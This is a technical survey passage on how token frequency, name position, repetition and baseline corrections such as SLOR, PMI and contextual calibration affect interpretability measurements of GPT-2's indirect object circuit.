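Word frequency can greatly change a model's probabilities but have little effect on its choices. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds a well-known grammar benchmark with words of different frequencies. Each item pairs an acceptable sentence, such as "This taxonomy alters these dealerships", with an unacceptable one, "This taxonomy alters this dealerships". The model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The words range in frequency from hundreds of occurrences per million words of text to less than one.

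Average log probability fell by 2.58 per word from the most common words to the rarest, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Both sentences in a pair usually contain the same rare words, so most of the drop in probability cancels when the two are compared. Accuracy fell most where the right answer depended on a fact about a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object or whether a noun refers to a woman. It fell little for rules that show in the form of the words, such as agreement in number.

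This cancellation doesn't occur in the indirect object task, where the right and wrong answers are different words, each with its own frequency. White and Arase also left proper nouns unchanged, so their results don't show what happens with rare names.

### Why single-token names are common names

Researchers usually avoid the complications of tokenization by using only single-token names. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) includes this restriction in its task description, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose the task partly because a single-token answer is easy to score.

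Restricting a prompt set to single-token names also removes rare names. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 entries, which its training procedure creates by merging strings that often occur together, so a name gets its own entry only if it was common enough in the text used for that procedure. The remaining names span a narrower range of frequencies, which probably makes name preferences smaller than they would be with arbitrary names. The restriction doesn't remove those preferences, since a model can still favor John over Mary even though both are single tokens.

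The restriction also affects whose names are in the set. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) collected 5,748 first names from US voter files and found that White people's names and men's names were more likely than others to be a single token. They used the tokenizer of BERT, an older Google model, and got similar results with GPT-2's. A circuit found on single-token names may work differently on the names left out. A later section covers the evidence on rare and common tokens.

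An and Rudinger also tested whether token count matters in itself. They gave BERT multiple-choice questions about social situations, varied the person's name, and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled the model. The pattern of mistakes differed between one-token and longer names of the same race and gender, and also between races when token count was the same. The results for GPT-2 were weaker. Bhetwal and colleagues saw no effect of token count on which name a model chose, but they studied only popular names, which probably vary less in length, and they dropped token count from their regression after inspecting a plot. The two studies measure different behaviors, so they don't necessarily conflict.

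### Leading spaces and partial names

Even a common name can be tokenized differently depending on where it appears in a prompt. GPT-2 splits "Nancy" into "N" and "ancy" at the start of a text, where no space precedes it. If a prompt opened with a name and repeated it later, the two occurrences would be different tokens, and a head that attends to exact earlier copies of a token would have no match. Templates that begin with "When" or "After" avoid this because every name then follows a space. A researcher looking up the answer's logit also needs to include the space, because "Mary" without it is a different token that rarely follows "to".

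For names of several tokens, a tempting shortcut is to score only the first token. The probability of the whole name is a product:

P(whole name) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first)

Scoring a name by its first token alone favors names with more tokens, because the first token is always at least as probable as the whole name and may also begin other words. For example, suppose "Mary" is a single token with a probability of 0.30, while the first token of a two-token name has a probability of 0.40 and the second has 0.50 given the first. The first-token score favors the two-token name, with a log ratio of ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30) = 0.29. But the whole name has a probability of only 0.20, so the correct log ratio is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.30) = −0.41. If two names begin with the same token, their first-token scores are identical and can't be used to compare them.

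Scoring the whole name fixes this, but part of the score would then measure how well the model continues a repeated string, which is a separate skill from working out who received the drink. The name has already appeared in the prompt, so once the model has produced the first token, it can often copy the rest. Stolfo and colleagues note that models predict such repeated text with very high confidence, and that induction heads are responsible for much of this behavior.

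### Prompts of unequal length

Names that take up more tokens also shift every token after them. If "John" takes up one position and another name takes up two, the verb and the final token fall at different positions in the two prompts, and averaging or patching by position mixes unrelated words. TransformerLens recommends choosing prompts of equal length or adding padding on the left so that the last tokens line up. Padding aligns only the end of the prompt, so the names can still be out of line.

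Many automated search methods avoid the problem by adding up each connection's importance over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that this can misrank connections. If a connection scores +100 at one position and −100 at another, the sum is zero and the method discards it. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When they ranked GPT-2 small's connections on the indirect object task with and without cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% differed, compared with 3.9% between rankings made by the same method on different subsets of the data.

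Their solution is a schema, which divides every prompt into labeled spans that can differ in length. In a prompt about how long a war lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" would both fill the span for the subject. The method works in four steps:

1. Estimate the importance of each connection between individual tokens.
2. Add up the scores of all the connections that link the same two spans.
3. Average these sums over the prompts and build a circuit out of spans.
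4. To test the circuit on a prompt, translate each span back into that prompt's own tokens.

Haklay and colleagues had a language model write and apply the schemas. They found that the resulting circuits reproduced the full model's answers with far fewer connections than circuits that ignored position.

The second step brings back some of the original problem on a smaller scale. If a connection scores +3 at the first token of a name and −2 at the second, the span gets a score of 1. A longer name also adds more terms to the sum. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so a schema with separate labels for the IO and the subject can't combine ABBA and BABA prompts. A schema aligns the prompts but doesn't determine how to score a multi-token answer. On this task, Haklay and colleagues still compared the logits of two single-token names.

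They also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. This is reasonable for studying how the model succeeds, but it removes the prompts on which a name preference outweighs the role effect. About half of the prompts with Lisa as the subject and Katie as the IO would probably drop out, which would inflate the pair's average score.

### A version of the task without tokenization

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) avoids these difficulties by training small models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. The vocabulary contains only six names, each a single token, and two markers, one for the start of the sequence and one that comes just before the answer. A sequence might be the start marker, John, Mary, John, the answer marker, Mary.

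There are 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs of names, and either name can be the one that repeats, so there are 60 possible sequences. Every training batch contains all 60. Each pair of names therefore appears in both orders and both roles, as in the four-prompt design, and every name is the right answer equally often, so the data don't favor any name.

Under these conditions, a single layer with two attention heads solves the task perfectly. With only one head, the model gives each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%. In the two-head model, one head mainly raises the logits of both names, and the other mainly raises the correct name's logit relative to the wrong one's. The first head would have little effect on the logit difference, although it helps rule out the four names that aren't in the prompt.

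In the symbolic task, a circuit with 2 attention heads is enough to choose between two names that differ in neither frequency nor length. The task can't show how a model handles a preference for John, because it includes no such preference. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complex because those models learn many tasks at once. But the small models also lack MLPs and normalization and don't process natural sentences, so comparing them with GPT-2 small doesn't show which of these differences explains why its circuit has 26 heads and theirs has 2.

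## Order of mention and repetition

Two names can be equally common and equally long and still differ in where they stand in the prompt and how often they appear. Either difference can change the logit difference. Researchers may call both effects positional, and they use the same word for a signal inside the circuit, so it helps to separate three things:

- An order preference favors the name mentioned first, or the one mentioned second, whatever its role.
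- A copying tendency raises the logit of any token that has already appeared in the prompt, and can raise it further for a name that has appeared twice.
- The position signal is information about where the repeated name first stood. The S-Inhibition Heads pass it to the Name Mover Heads, which then attend less to that place.

The first two can distort a score. The third is part of the proposed algorithm.

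### How each effect changes the score

Suppose each effect has a strength of 1 logit. The order preference adds 1 to the first name, the copying tendency adds 1 to a name for each mention, and the position signal takes 1 from the name at the marked place. (In the real circuit it does this indirectly, by redirecting attention.) Their contributions to the score are then:

| Effect | ABBA (IO first) | BABA (IO second) | Average |
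|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the first name | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Copying tendency | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Position signal | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Averaging over both orders cancels the order preference but not the position signal. The position signal marks the subject's position, which is second in ABBA and first in BABA, so it helps the IO in both orders. In the four-term formula, it therefore belongs to the role effect a, not to the order preference p.

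The copying tendency is harder to remove. In every standard prompt the subject appears twice and the IO once, so swapping the names' roles also swaps how often each is mentioned. Balancing names and orders therefore does not reduce the copying tendency's effect on the average, and the mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small is a net figure that includes it. If the subject's extra mention raised its logit by 1, the rest of the model would have to favor the IO by 4.56. A preference for the most recent name has the same effect, because S2 is always the last name before the answer.

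Order preferences can differ in direction between prompt sets. The model leaned toward the second name on the four TransformerLens pairs, while Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) found better performance when the IO came first. The chat models in the name-bias study strongly favored the first option. Researchers therefore have to measure the preference on their own prompts.

The copying tendency also varies with the number of repetitions. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability as the next word. Right after the repetitions, the probability rose with the number of copies and leveled off at about 20. In a new clause after them, it rose to a peak and then fell in all 13 models tested. The average drop from a word's peak to its value at 30 copies ranged from 14% to 73%. In four models, the noun's probability in the new clause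 was between 0.04 and 0.26 after 30 copies, but below 0.001 when the noun was absent.

In the indirect object task, the answer also comes in a later clause, and the logit of a name mentioned once is compared with that of a name mentioned twice. In 11 of the 13 models, the average curve peaked at three copies or more, so a second mention of a name would probably still raise its logit. This is only a rough guide to GPT-2 small, which was not among the models. The experiment also repeated nouns back to back and did not test exactly two copies.

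### Separating place from name

Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition Heads and found that these heads pass on both the subject's earlier position and its name. To separate the two, the researchers used altered prompts that reverse the position, the name or both.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on new prompts in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In one prompt, Nick and John have been at a car dealership, and Nick then offers someone a nail. The subject is Nick, who is mentioned first, and the answer is John. The table shows the effect of taking the heads' outputs from variants of such a prompt. The model's input is still the original prompt, and the score is still the logit of the original IO minus that of the original subject.

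| Names in the altered prompt | Place of repeated name | Repeated name | Score in the original study | Score predicted by the benchmark's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick and John, then Nick (unaltered) | original | original | 3.55 | 2.82 |
| John and Nick, then Nick | reversed | original | −0.99 | −1.19 |
| John and Nick, then John | original | reversed | 1.77 | 1.29 |
| Nick and John, then John | reversed | reversed | −3.16 | −2.73 |
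| Max and Fred, then Max | original | unrelated | 2.45 | – |
| Fred and Max, then Max | reversed | unrelated | −1.96 | – |

In the second row, the repeated name is still Nick, but it now comes second. The heads therefore mark the second position, which John holds in the original prompt. The position steers the Name Mover Heads away from John, the right answer, while the name steers them toward him. The position has the stronger effect, so the score becomes negative.

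Wang and colleagues' weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name summarize all six conditions. Mueller and colleagues left out the unrelated names and fitted

score ≈ 0.048 + 2.005 × position + 0.768 × name

with the same coding as before, +1 for original information and −1 for reversed. Reversing the position changes the score by twice its weight, so by about 4.6 logits in the original study and 4.0 in the benchmark. Reversing the name changes it by about 2.0 and 1.5. Position has 70% of the combined weight in the first study and 72% in the second, so the balance between the two held up on new prompts.

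The constant of 0.048 helps check for the copying tendency. If GPT-2 small had a preference for the repeated name that didn't depend on the S-Inhibition Heads, that preference would remain when their signals were reversed. It would lower all four scores and make the constant negative. The constant is almost zero, and the first four scores in the original study average +0.29. Either such a preference is small in the trained model, or something else that favors the IO offsets it.

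The formula describes averages much better than individual prompts. Mueller and colleagues tried to isolate each signal within the heads' outputs so that they could change one and predict the resulting score. Their best method, which searched for directions in those outputs, had a mean squared error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name. The root-mean-square errors are therefore about 1.5 logits, roughly half of an ordinary score. Some of this error may come from imperfect separation of the signals. The formula also gives the same prediction for every pair of names, so any preference for a particular name adds to the error.

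Anyone reusing the benchmark should check its labels. Its text describes the prompt with Nick and John, then John, as reversing the name but keeping the position. The prompt reverses both, because the original repeats Nick, who is mentioned first, while this one repeats John, who is mentioned second. With the original study's four scores, the labels in the text would give a position weight of −0.10, and the correct labels would give about 2.4. The benchmark's fitted weight is 2.005, so the mistake is probably only in the description.

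Wang and colleagues traced the position signal back to the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. When they altered the position information in those heads' outputs, they got at least 88% of the drop they had seen with the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore pass on mainly the position, and information about the name itself must arrive by another route, perhaps directly from S2.

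"Position" here probably means how far back the earlier mention is. When Wang and colleagues took the S-Inhibition outputs from prompts with longer openings but the same distance between S1 and S2, the score changed only from 3.56 to 3.57. Such a signal can point to either name, unlike a fixed preference for the first name.

### The below-chance phase in training

A copying tendency is easier to see before a model has learned to counteract it. For example, accuracy in the training runs in *Detection Without Suppression* dipped below chance and then recovered. Patching S2 with an activation from a prompt without the repetition raised Pythia-160M's score during the dip and lowered it afterward.

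Accuracy fell to 41%. If the model had merely failed to use the repetition, accuracy would have stayed near 50%, and removing the repetition would have made little difference. The S-Inhibition Heads, which eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the score as the Name Mover Heads, had no large measurable effect during the dip. This suggests that the model first develops a preference for the repeated name and only later develops the mechanism that overrides it.

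In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) examined this sequence more closely, balancing the roles and the order of the names so that name and order preferences should largely cancel in the mean. At the lowest point in Pythia-160M, the mean score was −0.753 and accuracy was 31.7%. The role effect was therefore negative, as expected from an unopposed copying tendency. At that point, the model was still getting better at predicting ordinary text.

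The dip is a preference between two low-probability names. The subject had an average probability of 2.4% and the IO 1.2%, and on 98.7% of prompts the model's top prediction was neither name. Greedy accuracy would have been close to zero and would not have shown the effect.

The patching result alone doesn't show that repetition is the cause. Dahiya and Blondin also replaced the activation at S2 with a random vector of the same size, which contains no information from any prompt. The results were almost identical:

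| Replacement at S2 | Change at the lowest point | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from a prompt without the repetition | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Random vector | +0.920 | −4.126 |

Both replacements remove all the information at S2, including which name is there and its place in the sentence. The experiment therefore shows that the contents of S2 hurt early and help later, but not which part is responsible. The control in *Detection Without Suppression*, where the same patch at another position changed nothing, may not help much. The two prompts are identical up to S2, and activations don't depend on later tokens, so a patch at any earlier position would have no effect.

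On one set of prompts, Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 of the model's 144 heads that seemed to make the early answers worse. On separate prompts with different names and templates, they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, and the score rose by 0.80. It also rose by 0.29 in Pythia-410M and 0.38 in Pythia-1B, with heads chosen in the same way.

To test whether the heads were copying a name, they then replaced only the information that the heads read at S1 with information from a prompt that had a different name there. In Pythia-160M, the repeated name's logit fell by 2.03 and the substituted name's logit rose by 2.26. The heads' output changed to match the name they read, which a general bias toward the subject wouldn't explain.

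The head that most strongly suppresses the subject in the finished model was almost inactive at that stage. It placed less than 1% of its attention on S2 at the lowest point, 85% a thousand training steps later and 93% at the end. When Dahiya and Blondin copied this head's final parameters into the early model, the score rose from −0.753 to +0.849, closing 35% of the gap to the finished model. The same change closed 68% of the gap in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B. This head can reverse the early preference on many prompts, but it is only part of the mechanism.

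Components change what they do as the rest of the model changes. In the finished Pythia-160M, the same 21 heads were no longer consistently harmful, and in one comparison they had become useful. The final score of 3.79 is therefore not a suppression effect of about 4.5 minus a fixed copying penalty of about 0.75. A score near zero during the recovery is also ambiguous, because the model could have no role effect or two strong ones that cancel.

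Copying also developed before suppression in two GPT-2 models trained independently at Stanford. Early in training, removing information about the repetition from the first MLP's output raised their scores by 1.12 and 1.47, while disabling the head that would later suppress the subject did almost nothing. By the end, removing the same information lowered the scores by more than 4. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying develops first. Suppression may be useful only after the model has learned to copy, or the order may come from the training data.

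### Repeating the indirect object as well

When a prompt repeats both the subject and the IO, the three-step algorithm gives no answer. A copying tendency no longer favors the subject when each name appears twice, and it may favor the IO when the IO appears three times. These prompts therefore test the algorithm and change the balance of repetition at the same time.

Nainani and colleagues used two such variants, DoubleIO and TripleIO, named for the number of times the IO appears. They compared GPT-2 small with the original circuit running on its own. Both still favored the IO, although the literal algorithm would not. More surprisingly, the circuit outscored the full model. Its faithfulness, the circuit's score divided by the model's, was 1.285 on DoubleIO and 2.586 on TripleIO.

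This happens because Wang and colleagues defined the circuit to include each head only at certain positions in the prompt. The Duplicate Token and Induction Heads are included only at S2, and mean ablation replaces their outputs at all other positions with averages. When the IO appears a second time, the full model can detect the repetition, but the isolated circuit detects only the subject's repetition and therefore suppresses only the subject. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking".

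As tested, the isolated circuit finds the earlier copy of the name at S2 and avoids it. This rule is narrower than the three-step algorithm, so the circuit's success is not evidence for that algorithm. The researcher supplies part of the rule by choosing S2 as the place to look. Standard prompts can't distinguish the rule from the algorithm because only the subject repeats. A faithfulness above 1 shows that the circuit omits something that lowers the full model's score, so above 1, a higher number means a worse match.

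Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the two variants and found circuits with 120 and 130 connections. These reused the original heads and added connections into them. The model seems to handle the new prompts with mostly the same parts, even though the three-step description no longer fits what those parts do.

Repeating the IO does lower the full model's score, by an amount that depends heavily on where the repetition occurs. In the test by Wang and colleagues, adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" lowered the score by about 2.3 logits. They noticed that the S-Inhibition Heads then attended to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, so the heads were probably suppressing both names to some degree.

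A 2026 test placed the extra mention in the name of a park. For example, one prompt had John and Mary going to "Mary Park" before John gave a drink to someone, and its matched prompt used "Cedar Park" instead. Over 128 matched pairs, built from 8 templates and 16 pairs of names, the extra mention lowered the score by only 0.23 on average. The share of prompts in which the IO ranked above the subject fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt. The effect varied widely (standard deviation 0.84), and the 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 0.08 to 0.38 if the pairs are treated as independent.

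The effect was small even though the Duplicate Token Heads detected the repetition. From the "Mary" in the park's name, they placed 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the earlier "Mary", about as much as they give to a repeated subject. In the Cedar Park prompts, the figure was close to zero. But the S-Inhibition Heads mostly kept attending to S2. Detecting a duplicate isn't enough to suppress it, so the second step of the algorithm is wrong as a general description. The S-Inhibition Heads seem to act on a duplicate mainly when it is at the position they attend to, which is usually the subject of the last clause.

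This would also explain why the extra sentence lowered the score about ten times as much as the park did. "Mary had a good day" makes Mary the subject of her own clause, which may be enough to draw the S-Inhibition Heads' attention. But the two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

The net change of 0.23 may also combine two larger, opposing effects. An extra "Mary" could raise the logit for "Mary" through copying and lower it through suppression. A gain of 1 and a loss of 1.23 would give the same result as no gain and a loss of 0.23. The control doesn't help separate these effects, because "Cedar" differs from "Mary" not only in repetition but also in not being a person's name in these prompts. A third version with an unrelated name, such as "Susan Park", would show how much of the change comes from adding any name there. Separating copying from suppression would still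 require an intervention on the heads, such as blocking the S-Inhibition Heads' access to the park's name and measuring whether the logit for "Mary" rises.

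## Subtracting a baseline

A role swap needs a second prompt in which the wrong answer becomes the right one. When no such prompt exists, or when the question concerns a single prompt, researchers often measure the model's preference on a reference prompt and subtract it:

corrected score = score(prompt) − score(reference prompt)

Both scores compare the same two answers. If the model prefers "John" to "Mary" by 1 logit on the reference, the correction adds 1 to the score when Mary is the IO and subtracts 1 when John is. It cancels only influences that are equally strong on both prompts, so the corrected score depends on which reference is used.

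### Four references for one pair of names

Consider an invented model and the prompt "When Gwen and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Suppose the following influences add up to its preference for "Gwen" over "Paul":

| Influence | Logits in favor of Gwen |
|---|---|
| Frequency (Paul is more common) | −1.5 |
| Sentence frame (the wording suits Gwen better) | +0.5 |
| Presence in the context (the rarer name gains more from a mention) | +0.8 |
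| Order (the model leans toward the second name) | −0.6 |
| Paul's second mention | −0.5 |
| Suppression of the subject | +4.3 |
| Score | 3.0 |

The subject always has the extra mention, so the role effect in the four-term formula is 4.3 − 0.5 = 3.8. A good correction should turn the 3.0 into 3.8.

The first of the four references below contains no text, and each later one adds more of the original prompt. The researcher compares the logits of "Gwen" and "Paul" on all four, even where neither name appears.

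- The empty prompt has only the marker that begins a text.
- The content-free prompt is "When N/A and N/A went to the store, N/A gave a drink to".
- The prompt with three other names is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts of this kind for ablation.
- The prompt with both names but no roles is "When Gwen and Paul went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

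Suppose also that the frame favors Gwen by only 0.3 when "N/A" fills the slots, because the sentence no longer reads like one about people.

| Reference | Removes | Leaves, besides the role effect | Score on reference | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Frequency | Frame, presence, order | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Content-free | Frequency, most of the frame | Rest of the frame, presence, order | −1.2 | 4.2 |
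| Three other names | Frequency, frame | Presence, order | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Both names, no roles | Frequency, frame, presence, order | Nothing | −0.8 | 3.8 |

Removing only the effect of token frequency hardly reduces the error here. The raw score is 0.8 too low, and the score corrected with the empty prompt is 0.7 too high, because frequency had been offsetting other influences that raise the score.

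Real models don't add influences this simply. Liu and colleagues found that frequency matters less as a text goes on, so a baseline from an empty prompt probably overstates its effect. If the frequency gap between Paul and Gwen were 1.5 logits at the start but 0.9 by the end of the sentence, subtracting 1.5 would overcorrect by 0.6.

A placeholder can also carry information. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes this problem in tasks where a model judges whether one text follows from another. Replacing both texts with "N/A" biases the model toward answering yes, apparently because the texts are identical. The content-free prompt above has a similar flaw, since it repeats "N/A" three times and the model may respond to the repetition.

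None of the four references removes the effect of Paul's second mention. A reference that named him twice could, but the model might then detect the repetition and suppress his name, in which case subtracting that reference would remove part of the behavior under study.

### SLOR, domain-conditional PMI and contextual calibration

Researchers developed three well-known corrections for other purposes, and each one compares a probability with a reference.

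The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, is a score for how well formed a sentence is:

SLOR(sentence) = [log P(sentence) − log P_unigram(sentence)] ÷ length

The unigram probability is the product of the tokens' individual frequencies. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) explains why it is subtracted, using two equally fluent sentences, one about France and one about Tuvalu. A model will probably give the Tuvalu sentence a lower probability because "Tuvalu" is a rarer word, and subtracting the unigram term compensates for this. Dividing by length keeps long sentences from scoring worse than short ones.

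The reference in SLOR is a table of frequencies and not a prompt. For two single-token names, the length is 1 and the corrected score becomes

logit difference − ln(frequency of IO ÷ frequency of S)

This removes frequency at full strength and leaves the frame, presence and order.

Domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a method for multiple-choice questions from Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*. Their concern was that several wordings of the same answer share its probability. Asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water, a model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't among the options, and leave little for "Whirlpool bath", which is the right one. The method ranks answers by

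log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | domain premise)

The domain premise is a short string, usually the end of the prompt, that signals the kind of answer expected but leaves out the question. For "The bar closed because", it is "because". Holtzman and colleagues used this instead of an empty prompt because their estimates of an answer's probability without any context varied wildly. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn to predict isolated excerpts, and many answers are very rare in web text.

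Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) introduced contextual calibration in *Calibrate Before Use*. They studied prompts with a few solved examples followed by a new input to classify. They found that GPT-3 favored answers that were frequent in the examples, near the end of the prompt or common in its training data. These biases resemble the copying tendency, the order preference and the token prior in the indirect object task.

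To correct for all three, they replace the new input with "N/A" and record the probabilities p_cf that the model gives each answer. The corrected probabilities are

q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

In other words, they divide each answer's original probability by its content-free probability and choose the answer with the largest result. In one example, the model rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive. If it then rated a film review as 60% positive, the quotients would be 0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the corrected answer would be negative.

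Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so contextual calibration and domain-conditional PMI rank answers by the same formula with different references. For two single-token answers, the formula reduces to the baseline subtraction above:

[log P(IO | prompt) − log P(IO | reference)] − [log P(S | prompt) − log P(S | reference)] = score(prompt) − score(reference)

The reference in contextual calibration keeps the solved examples, where the possible answers appear in a fixed order. Subtracting it therefore removes more than subtracting the content-free prompt with three copies of "N/A", which contains neither name. Of the four references for Gwen and Paul, the one with both names but no roles is closest to the reference in contextual calibration.

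### How well these corrections work

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of content-free input matters. On a film review task, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." But on a news classification task, accuracy was 62.0% with "the man." and 64.5% with "N/A". Every input they tried improved on the uncorrected model, but the best choice depended on the task. In their main experiments they averaged three inputs.

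Domain-conditional PMI also helped on most tasks but not all. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on one set of science questions (OpenBookQA) from 33.2% to 58.0% and lowered it on another (ARC-Easy) from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues also scored answers by the domain premise alone, to check whether the model used the question. On a set of yes-or-no questions, this method gives the same answer every time. With the smallest GPT-3 model they tested, that answer was right 62.2% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the raw probabilities and 53.5% for domain-conditional PMI.

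*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared PMI with character-length normalization and with no normalization, using checkpoints of 26 models with 2 billion parameters each. The first measure was how far scores were above chance relative to noise, and the second was how steadily they rose during training. PMI won 66% of its comparisons on the first measure but only 18% on the second. The second result may be low because the reference probability also changes as the model trains, so a corrected score can fall while the model improves. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, PMI won only 17% of its comparisons on the first measure, although three models are too few to establish a trend with size.

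Other recent results also suggest caution. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares English and Spanish models trained on the same knowledge. On ARC-Easy, PMI narrowed the gap between them only from 5.3 to 4.4 percentage points and reduced the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) reports that three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. The study kept PMI as its main rule because the researchers had chosen it in advance, which at least prevented them from picking the rule with the best results. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) still uses PMI for three benchmarks, with "Answer:" as the reference, but uses raw probabilities for a grammar test built from matched sentences.

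SLOR tends to correct too much. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced its fixed weights with two fitted ones:

acceptability ∝ [log P(sentence) − β × log P_unigram(sentence) + γ] ÷ length

SLOR is the case where β = 1 and γ = 0. Fitting β and γ to people's ratings of 1,450 sentences gave a β below 1 in every model. β was generally smaller in larger models, which were better at predicting rare words from context. The fitted version increased the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) similarly notes that SLOR worked best for earlier models, while a score that corrects only for length worked best for later ones.

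Even a well-chosen correction may be a weaker control than a matched pair. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show that SLOR equals the average PMI between each token and the text before it. They tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with raw probability, SLOR and three other scores. None did better than 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same models chose the grammatical sentence in closely matched pairs about 80% of the time. These are different measures, but the result fits their explanation that a sentence's probability depends heavily on how likely its message is. SLOR corrects for word frequency but leaves most of the effect of the message's likelihood in place.

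### The shared-term trap

Plotting the corrected effect against the baseline is an unreliable way to test whether the effect is larger for rare tokens. The corrected effect has the baseline subtracted from it, so the baseline is on both axes, and this alone can create a slope.

Chauhan and Shah (2026) point this out in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, which is mainly about how one network can pass abilities to another through seemingly unrelated outputs. In a separate experiment, they told a small Llama chat model that it loved a certain number and asked for its favorite animal. For each of 56 animals, P is the animal's probability with that instruction and Q is the probability without it. When they regressed log(P/Q) on log Q, the slope was −0.545 and R² was 0.699, so rarer animals seemed to gain much more.

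Since log(P/Q) = log P − log Q, the slope is

cov(log P − log Q, log Q) ÷ var(log Q) = b − 1

where b is the slope from regressing log P on log Q. If P and Q are unrelated, b is 0 and the slope is −1. For example, suppose P is 0.01 for three tokens whose Q values are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The ratios are 10, 1 and 0.1, a perfect negative trend, although P is the same for all three.

Chauhan and Shah then used the absolute lift, P − Q, as the outcome. The slope became −0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to +0.01, and R² fell to 0.093. They concluded that the apparent frequency effect was largely an artifact.

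The warning about the shared term is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. A slope of −0.545 means that b = 0.455. Together with the reported R², this implies a correlation of about 0.79 between log P and log Q, so the two are strongly related. Chauhan and Shah also mention another possible baseline, in which the instruction adds the same amount to every animal's logit. For rare tokens, P is then proportional to Q, so b is 1 and the expected slope is 0. Compared with that baseline, a slope of −0.545 would show that the instruction raises the logits of rarer animals more.

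The two slopes also have different units. The first is the change in log(P/Q) for a tenfold increase in Q, and the second is the change in probability, so the drop from −0.545 to −0.006 doesn't measure how much of the effect was spurious. The R² values are easier to compare. An R² of 0.093 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.30, which is weak but not obviously zero.

Absolute lift has the same scale problem as any score based on probabilities. The table shows the effect of adding 2 to one token's logit:

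| Q | P | P ÷ Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 7.4 | 0.0006 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 1.1 | 0.085 |

The lift is about 550 times as large in the second row as in the first. A real tendency to push rare tokens harder could therefore disappear when lift is the outcome. Lift also contains the shared term, since Q is part of P − Q, but the term has little influence when Q is small.

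A safer test is to regress log P on log Q and report b. The baseline then appears on only one side of the regression, and the researcher has to say which value of b would mean "no frequency effect". That value is 0 if the prompt should override the baseline, or 1 if the prompt should multiply every probability by the same factor. When some probabilities are high, log-odds are better than log probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit adds 2 to the log-odds in every row of the table.

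The same problem affects baseline-corrected scores in the indirect object (IO) task. Suppose a model favors the IO by 3.5 logits whatever the names. The corrected score is then 4.5 for a pair where the reference favors the subject by 1, and 2.5 where it favors the IO by 1. A plot of the corrected scores would make the circuit appear to have a larger effect for disfavored names, although the final score is 3.5 for every pair.

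Role swaps are less vulnerable. If s₁ and s₂ are the two scores of a swapped pair, the covariance of their half-sum and half-difference across pairs is

(var(s₁) − var(s₂)) ÷ 4

If the two scores vary equally, the arithmetic creates no correlation between the estimated role effect and the estimated preference.

### When a role swap is enough

If the two names can trade roles, averaging the scores from the original and swapped prompts makes the baseline unnecessary. With Gwen and Paul, changing the giver to Gwen makes Paul the IO and gives a raw score of 4.6. The table shows the result of each correction for both prompts.

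| Reference | Gwen is IO | Paul is IO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Empty | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Content-free | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Three other names | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Both names, no roles | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

If the reference favors Gwen by R, the correction subtracts R from one score and adds R to the other, so R cancels out in the average. This is true of any reference, even a poor one, as long as the researcher uses the same one for both prompts. In a real model, the average could still include the interaction between role and order, which the invented model lacks.

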